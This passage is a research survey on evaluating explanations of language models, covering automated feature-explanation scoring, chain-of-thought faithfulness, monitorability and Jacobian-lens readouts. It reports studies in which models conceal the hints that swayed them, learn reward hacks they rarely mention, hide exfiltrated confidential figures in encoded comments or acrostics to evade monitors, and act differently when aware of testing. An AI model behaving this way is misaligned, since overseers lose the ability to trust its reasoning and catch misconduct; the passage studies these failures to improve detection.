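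Fuzzing and detection cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, and their scores agree with people's ratings about as well. When people rated how well 81 explanations matched the text, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues also found that explanations written from a feature's strongest examples tended to be too narrow and did worse on text that activated the feature weakly, which a test using only the strongest examples would not show.

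For some features, the effect on the output is easier to describe than the input. One feature makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. To score such cases, Paulo and colleagues activate the feature artificially while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the explanation becomes to a scoring model that has read the result:

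*S* = E[log *p*(explanation | altered text)] − E[log *p*(explanation | normal text)]

This intervention score tests the kind of causal claim that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a feature that seems meaningless may just have a label that describes what activates it instead of how it affects the model's output.

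### Scoring without the explanation

A good score for an explanation should depend on what the explanation says. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. Each stored run has about twenty excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't. In each active excerpt, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In each inactive excerpt, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average active excerpt, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold, so inactive excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active ones.

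Chen's simplest rule is to answer "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from *n*, without using the explanation or the text. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code. Over 1,001 runs on 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had produced the stored scores reached 0.838. In one run, every inactive excerpt had two marks and every active one had a single mark, so counting marks classified all 25 excerpts correctly.

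The comparison is slightly unfair because the rule uses *n*, which the language models didn't have. A version without *n* answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the largest number in the run. This version scored 0.905. On 500 new features, with the rule fixed in advance, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from another model, Gemma, the difference was too uncertain to tell which scored higher.

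Simulation scores have a similar problem. On OpenAI's published data, a correlation of 0.2 requires no knowledge of which words activate a neuron. The files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first, and a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the explanations, averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

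Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule on the same items, and if a wrong explanation does not. For a scorer *f*, an explanation *e*, a shuffled explanation *e*′ taken from another feature, and a set *G* of rules that ignore explanations,

score(*f*, *e*) > max score(*g*) and score(*f*, *e*′) ≤ max score(*g*)

where the maximum is over all the rules *g* in *G*.

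To see whether any scorer could meet this standard, Chen built a cleaner test for 49 features. Chen used 64-token excerpts, called natural windows, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average correlation between its predicted activations and the true ones was 0.331 with real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that always picked the same position scored 0.015, so Jev met both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

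The standard is sensible, but in practice it covers only the rules that someone has thought to include. Chen found the counting rule only by examining how the software places its marks.

Chen's results don't show that the language models were counting marks, only that counting would have worked. When Chen rebuilt the test so that active and inactive excerpts had similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Llama had therefore probably earned its score by other means, although the original items could not have shown this.

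Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the natural windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For one pair of autoencoders, whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03, removing the shortcut changed the difference by 0.004. These results are weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because the ranking test used one scorer and Chen could not establish how large a distortion would have to be for the test to detect it. Rankings may also be fragile for other reasons. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the settings of the scoring pipeline affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

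### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's output by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then infers what the model would output for a different input or says that the explanation doesn't give enough information to tell. An explanation is precise if these inferences match the model's actual outputs, and general if it supports inferences about inputs unlike the original.

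Suppose a model explains that it translated "the doctor" as *el doctor* because most doctors are men. An observer would infer that the model will translate "the nurse" as *la enfermera*, and can check whether it does. If the model instead explains that Spanish nouns have a gender, that is true but doesn't help the observer predict how it will translate "the nurse". An explanation that applied only to sentences about doctors might be very precise but not general.

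Observers can also predict well without using the explanation, as when the workers in González and colleagues' study answered the questions themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests people and language models both before and after they see the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a similar comparison and reports the share of errors that the explanation removes:

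(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Raising prediction accuracy from 70% to 80% would remove a third of the errors. In that study, models' explanations of their own answers removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of errors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

If the task is to predict the model's original output, an explanation can succeed just by revealing that output. From "The reviewer clearly hated this film", an observer can infer that the model classified the review as negative, but not how it did so. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, check whether an observer (in their case another model) can recover the output from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks. They measure the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two gains with equal weight.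 If 90 of 100 explanations leaked and raised accuracy by 50 points, while the other ten added nothing, the ordinary average gain would be 45 points and the adjusted gain 25, so the adjustment reduces the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it.

Asking observers to predict the model's answer to an altered input mostly avoids the problem, because an explanation of the original answer can't simply state the new one. But if most alterations leave the answer unchanged, observers who know the original answer can do well by repeating it. Observers who don't get the explanation should therefore see the original answer too.

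### Interpretability tools on the same test

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to behaviour that nobody had planted. Most earlier tests of this kind used hints that researchers had inserted into prompts (see the next section). In this study, an AI agent looked through models' responses for something unexpected, then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

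In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses, typically saying 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the mistake. The explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic therefore supported correct predictions about several edits.

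The team turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then did the same with help from one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

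None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions. The result was the same for both target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor. The tools' output changed some answers, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. It usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

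The same kinds of tools did well in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier because the quirk showed up as a concept that was not in the prompt. In the new test, the cause was in the prompt, where Opus could read it, and the hard part was working out which detail mattered.

The predictor was not allowed to change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment, so it could not use the causal methods of the previous section. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do. The explanations in this study are claims about behaviour, so the test would not distinguish between two quite different mechanisms inside Gemma that could both make it rely on parameter names.

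### What an explanation adds to a forecast

A tool or explanation might improve predictions just by giving the predictor more relevant text to think about. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, have a way to check for this. They study AI agents that propose experiments and explain what they expect to happen. A forecasting model predicts the result of each experiment three times: from a description of the experiment (*D*), from the description plus the agent's explanation (*M*), and from the description plus an explanation written for a different case (*S*). If *R* is the average error in each condition, the two gains are

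*G*_description = *R*_D − *R*_M

*G*_alignment = *R*_S − *R*_M

The first is positive if the explanation supports better predictions than the description alone. The second is positive if it also supports better predictions than someone else's explanation, which shows that its content matters for this particular case.

Across 336 cases, the team could not confirm that the agents' explanations improved the forecasts. In one set of experiments, the forecaster predicted the effects of chemicals, making each prediction twice. The right explanation reduced the disagreement between the two forecasts by 64.5%, and the wrong one reduced it by 59.1%. The average error hardly changed: it was 0.0206 with no explanation, 0.0204 with the right one and 0.0202 with the wrong one. The explanations made these forecasts more consistent but not more accurate, so treating consistency as a sign of understanding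 would have led to the wrong conclusion.

The method can detect a useful explanation when there is one. In a separate check, the researchers wrote notes that correctly described the pattern hidden in artificial data. These notes reduced the average error from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8, while false notes raised it to 8.2.

The comparison with a wrong explanation is harder to interpret in the chemical experiments, because the "wrong" explanation came from a case with the same task and planned change, but a different random seed. In 27 of 36 such pairs, the change had an effect in the same direction in both cases, so an explanation of one was often a fair explanation of the other. Using a wrong explanation from a less similar case would make it easier to show a gain from the correct one, but that gain might only reflect that the correct explanation was about the right topic.

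Ning and colleagues' measure is for explanations of experiments, but it would transfer easily to explanations of a model's output, with an edit to the prompt as the planned experiment and the change in the model's behaviour as the result. Karvonen and colleagues already compare predictions made with and without a tool. If a future tool does improve predictions, the next step would be to give the predictor that tool's output for a different conversation and see whether the improvement disappears.

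## When the model explains itself

Asking a model to explain itself requires no access to its activations. But the explanation is only more output from the same system, and a model trained on human writing can produce convincing reasons whether or not they describe what it did.

### Reasons before and after the answer

A chain of thought can help to cause the answer because it comes first and becomes part of the model's input. A justification given after the answer can't have caused it, and can at best describe accurately how the model produced it.

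Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95 without writing any steps, and afterwards explained that it had carried the 1. The explanation was partly right. In Anthropic's trace, the final 5 did come from the 6 and the 9, through a path that worked like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. But the trace showed no carrying, and Claude left out a second path that estimated the sum.

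If Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, as Anthropic guesses, it could give this explanation without any intent to deceive. A chain of thought can also fail without such intent. The model's activations may favour an answer before it writes the first step. Because most arguments in the training text lead to their conclusions, the most likely continuation is then an argument for that answer. Every step may be true, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

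We can call Claude's account wrong only if we trust the trace, which is itself incomplete. Most tests of self-explanations instead change the question or the written reasoning and see what happens to the answer, so they don't rely on a second explanation such as the trace.

### Planting a hint

In one common test, a researcher asks the model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

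*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. It used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

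Later models learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more honest. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team corrected these figures for answer changes that would have happened by chance. In another experiment, they trained models in environments that rewarded wrong answers if a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

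How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but that study used only hints that invite the model to agree with someone. A model's faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the hints.

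Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether film A came out before film B and whether film B came out before film A. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both, which is contradictory, and their written reasoning often shifted to support whichever answer they gave. Such patterns appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

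The same Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three quarters of the hints in Anthropic's study, which is consistent with the 0.04% because the two rates have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had already swayed the model, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, including the many that gave the model no reason to go wrong. Their rate therefore mostly measures how often one kind of influence occurs, whereas Anthropic's measures how often the model admits an influence.

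A model may be disposed to use a hint before it has written anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that applied probes to a model's activations before its chain of thought began. These probes predicted hint use as accurately as a language model that had read the entire chain. Probes applied after the chain were more accurate than the language model. As with any probe, these results show that the activations contained the information, not that it had already determined the answer.

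### Cutting, corrupting and comparing

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) tests four changes: cutting the chain short and asking for the answer immediately, inserting mistakes into steps, rewording the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the model needs its written reasoning, cutting the chain short or inserting mistakes should often alter the answer.

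The results varied widely across the eight multiple-choice tasks. On algebra word problems, writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of those answers didn't depend on the text. Filler did not improve accuracy, which suggests the benefit came from the content of the reasoning and not from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Rewording the reasoning did little harm to accuracy, so the models were probably not storing information in their exact wording. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written than smaller ones did, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

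A chain of thought can be faithful even if the model doesn't need it to reach its answer. The model could work out each step internally, write the same steps down, and give the same answer if someone deleted them. The text would then describe the model's reasoning accurately without causing the answer. If changing a step does change the answer, that shows only that the model uses the text in some way. It might be copying the last number it sees.

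A third design compares the stated importance of each part of a question with its real importance. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed. A concept's real effect is how much changing it shifts the answers. Its stated effect is how often the explanations imply that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts.

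Suppose a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job. Changing their gender has an effect of 0.6 on its choice, changing their experience 0.2 and changing their age 0.1. Its explanations never cite gender, but cite experience 80% of the time and age 10% of the time. The correlation between each factor's effect and how often it is cited is about −0.43, so a reader who trusted the explanations would have a worse idea of what mattered than one who ignored them. Matton and colleagues found real explanations that hid the influence of social identity. On their questions about social bias, the older GPT-3.5 scored higher for faithfulness than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are more capable models.

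This design can uncover influences that nobody planted, which hint tests can't. But its results depend on the quality of the rewriting. If changing the applicant's gender also makes the sentence awkward, the awkwardness causes part of the measured effect.

### What an omission shows

An explanation that omits a hint can still give real reasons for the answer. Suppose a model is undecided between B and C, its reasoning slightly favours C, and a user's suggestion of C settles the choice. Removing the suggestion would change the answer, but removing the reasons might too. A hint test only removes the suggestion. The 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore means that about three quarters of the relevant explanations omitted something that affected the answer. It doesn't show how many of the reasons they gave had no effect.

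This reply is correct, but it is little help to someone who has to rely on the explanation. A reader who sees only medical reasons for a diagnosis will wrongly expect the same diagnosis from a prompt without the user's opinion, which is a failure of counterfactual simulatability. The explanation leaves out the influence of the user's opinion, which may be the only factor that reader needs to know about.

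*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by measuring two simpler properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Both measures are useful, but neither would reveal a good rationalisation. If a model argues competently for an answer it took from a hint, a person can follow the argument and reach that answer without learning about the hint.

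Another reply is that chains of thought should be more faithful when the model can't do the task without them. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results fit this. Anthropic's 2025 results seem to conflict with it, since both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but those hints supplied an answer, so the models could skip the work. The argument depends on whether the model needed the written steps to produce the particular output, and a question's difficulty is a poor guide to that when a shortcut is available.

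### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Much recent work measures a weaker property than faithfulness. A company that runs AI agents may only need to know whether someone reading the chain of thought could catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question may be whether a planted change influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

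The score, g-mean², combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. Judging by the name, it multiplies the two, so catching 80% and clearing 90% would give 0.72, and a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought are less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter chains, which often lack the evidence the monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly so. A monitor can't check the model's reasoning from an empty chain, even though the chain contains nothing false. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

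The gap did not close in two tests. One of them, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", repeats the pattern that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, although its reasoning was worse than Sol's in this respect. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have missed some of these acknowledgements.

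OpenAI also looked at individual transcripts and found that some of the scores were misleading. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra was easier to catch from its actions alone, but only because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler tricks such as acrostics. In another test, Sol's chains of thought raised false alarms because they mentioned hacks it had tried and then undone. A chain that reports more of what happened can therefore lower the score.

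The evidence is more reassuring for reasoning that a task requires. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide such reasoning inside unrelated text, though it could evade monitors on some tasks that need little reasoning. This supports the view that necessary reasoning is harder to fake, at least for this model and these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that the results highlight the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

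### Reading what the model does not write

One such method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It converts an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, either now or later. The researchers start by measuring how a small change to the vector **h** at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the last layer at the same or any later position *t*′. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

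*J*_ℓ = E[∂**h**_final(*t*′) / ∂**h**_ℓ(*t*)]

The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's own final step, in which a matrix *W* turns a vector into a score for each word or part of a word in the vocabulary:

lens(**h**_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ **h**_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to bring up a concept from the concept's role in any one prompt.

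Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the readout from the middle layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout from Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If a model gave those steps as its explanation, some internal evidence would support it, unlike Claude's explanation in the addition case.

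*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a linear approximation that estimates the average of future outputs. On this reading, "spider" in the list means that activations like this one make "spider" more likely across many contexts. That is a more modest claim than saying the list shows what the model is thinking, and it leaves open whether the model uses the concept for the answer at hand.

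### Checking the readouts

Some checks test only the arithmetic. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on small open models, compares the calculated Jacobian with the measured effect of slightly changing the activations, and reports agreement to within about 1–2%. This check is worth doing, but people can still misinterpret a correct calculation.

A match between the readout and what the model goes on to write is also weak evidence. The lens is built from effects on output words, so Gurnee and colleagues expected some match. Intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out are a better test. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activation alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 prompts of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced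 the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also considered whether the swap might be inserting the answer directly, which could happen if the "ant" direction contained a little of "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model was still using the concept to work out the answer.

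To see whether the lens directions had any special role, the team also represented each concept without using the lens, and split that representation in two. Swapping the part that the lens could express, typically 10–15% of the variance, flipped the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder flipped it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the lens part fixed. This comparison makes the swaps more convincing, although Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways still applies. The risk should be lower here because the lens directions come from general text, not from a search for whatever flips these particular answers.

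The same paper shows how easy it is to read too much into the list of words. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model then gave French answers when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout at similar rates in all the tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was using it.

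A concept's absence from the lens's readout also doesn't reliably show that the model isn't using it. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the line was. In the team's measurements, the lens never captured more than 10% of the variance in activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the lens mainly reads single tokens and works best in a limited range of layers.

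The line-width result suggests a possible reason for Claude's story about carrying the 1. If the two paths for addition work like the silent count, Claude may be unable to put them into words and may give the schoolbook account instead. Researchers could test this guess by looking for the rough estimate in the readout before and after asking Claude how it did the sum.

A lens scores the whole vocabulary at every layer and position, so anyone who looks long enough will find something suggestive. In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the target word in advance. They told the model to think of something while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the target word appeared at the top of the readout. Without the instruction, the rate was close to zero.

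Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. The original weights every position equally, so some very noisy positions corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The filter needs care, though, because a word that looks spurious to a researcher may be an accurate sign of something unexpected. This objection would be weaker if the filter were chosen on one set of prompts and applied unchanged to another.

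A model with a known hidden behaviour provides a firmer standard for judging an explanation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to have such a behaviour, and tests whether the probability the lens gives to certain groups of words distinguishes cases with the behaviour from cases without it. It includes a control group of words, and takes its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues instead of picking the layers that best match its own labels. Both choices leave less room to tune the readout towards the expected result.

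Known answers matter even more when a program learns to interpret the readouts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, train a classifier on Jacobian readouts at each token of a chain of thought to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. If all omitted hints are labelled unfaithful in the training data, the classifier will learn that mistake. It should also beat the much simpler method of reading the chain of thought. For this comparison, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, offer nine tasks with objective answers. They chose tasks where a GPT-5.2 monitor that only reads the text does poorly on unfamiliar cases.

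Anthropic already uses internal readouts to assess its most capable models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This measure differs from the monitorability that OpenAI measured because it concerns the model's internal states, whether or not the model wrote them down.

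The 43% figure is a causal claim based on a judge's reading of the readouts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An existing method could at least partly answer this. In an earlier evaluation, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Doing the same on a sample of the Mythos transcripts, and comparing the results with those of equally large changes along unrelated directions, would show how often the judge was right about the cause.

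## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

When an explanation passes a test, other explanations incompatible with it may pass too. Researchers studying a real model can rarely tell how many, because they propose only one explanation or a few. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by training networks small enough for a computer to search the candidates systematically.

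### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation has to specify which chain of simpler logic operations the network carries out, and which neurons carry out each operation. More than one chain can compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

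One of the team's two searches started from the network. For every possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. The team then looked for ways to assign a logic operation to each neuron in these circuits so that the operations matched the activations at every step. They found an average of 535.8 such assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

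They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They judged each placement by interchange intervention accuracy. Two binary inputs have four combinations, which make sixteen pairs of base and source, so a perfect score on all sixteen covers every possible swap of this kind. They found perfect placements for both algorithms they tested, 159 in total. In another network trained on XOR, they tested 56 ways of building XOR from "and", "or" and "not", and four aligned perfectly.

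One circuit from that second network, for which the team lists 24 interpretations, shows how this happens. One of its neurons is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. The explanations in this study have to describe each neuron as on or off, so someone must choose the activation above which the neuron counts as on.

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.777 | "On" above 0.987 |
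|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Low | Off | Off |
| Both 0 | Middle | On | Off |
| Exactly one is 1 | High | On | On |

With the lower threshold, the neuron represents "not both". In one reading that uses this threshold, the output neuron doesn't use this value and gets the answer from the neighbouring neuron instead. With the higher threshold, the same neuron represents "exactly one", which is already the answer, and in one reading the output neuron copies it. The two readings differ on where the network solves the problem, but the activations are consistent with both.

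The two labels conflict less than they seem to, though, because the neuron has three levels of activity and each label treats two of them as the same. A description that distinguished all three levels would replace both labels. The paper's general definitions allow features with three values, but its searches used only features with two.

The counts also include near-duplicates. Two of the 24 readings differ only in whether the output neuron depends on one neuron in the previous layer or on two. Méloux and colleagues got their total for the XOR example by adding the results of the two searches, which doesn't show how many explanations would survive both. The totals are therefore higher than the number of substantially different explanations, but two would be enough to show that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

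Wider networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic operations at once reduced the numbers, up to about four operations. Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

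The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of its final layers. They searched only those layers, which have three neurons each, because searching the rest was infeasible. The result shows that the problem occurs with real data, but is much weaker evidence that it does in large networks.

Reporting a circuit that works is reasonable, since eighty-five circuits can each be sufficient without contradicting one another. The problem arises when someone claims that one of them is how the network does the task. Méloux and colleagues cite phrases from well-known papers, such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit", as signs that the field assumes there is only one circuit.

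### Two mechanisms for the same task

Researchers can't list every candidate for a larger network, but rivals sometimes come to light when two teams study the same task. One such task involves rearrangements. Five objects in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the one that combines them. (Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements the group S₅.)

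Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks solve such tasks with matrices. The network represents each rearrangement *a* by a matrix *ρ*(*a*), multiplies the two matrices it needs, and gives every candidate answer *c* a score of

tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, it exactly undoes the combination of *a* and *b*, and the score is at its highest. The team supported this account with evidence from the weights and outputs, and by removing parts of the network.

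Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reported a different mechanism. In their account, neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as the 24 that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement does that and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination must move the first object to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices. These researchers also believed they had completely reverse-engineered their networks, and they pointed out that their account conflicted with the earlier paper.

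Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu and colleagues who replied to Makelov) addressed the conflict in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure in the networks that neither team had described, and used it to build a fuller account that partly unites the two teams' explanations.

They also used a harder test, which turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. One can find the accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but a good explanation should let one guarantee a high figure with less work, because it shows which calculations one can skip. For S₅, their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

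Two explanations that had satisfied their authors fell short on a stricter test. The newer explanation is probably incomplete too, since it could not guarantee 95% for more than half of the networks.

### Rivals that evidence can and cannot separate

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines the choice between two theories when it supports them equally well. Sometimes this is temporary, because the theories disagree about something that nobody has checked yet. In the doctor example, a sentence about a woman doctor would distinguish between the two readings of the neuron. The conflict over rearrangements was also at least partly temporary.

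In other cases, the theories make the same predictions about every possible observation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a moving object in different terms. More experiments can't help anyone choose between them, though they could also be seen as two ways of writing down one theory.

Whether the XOR network belongs in the second group depends on what counts as an observation. Researchers know every weight and can run every input, which is a reason to put it there, but that doesn't settle the choice between two near-duplicate readings of its circuit. In one reading, the output neuron is on whenever a certain neuron, *X*, is off. In the other, it is on when *X* is off and its neighbour *Y* is on. The readings agree on all four inputs because *Y* is always on when *X* is off. A researcher could separate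 them by forcing both *X* and *Y* off, since the output should then be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second.

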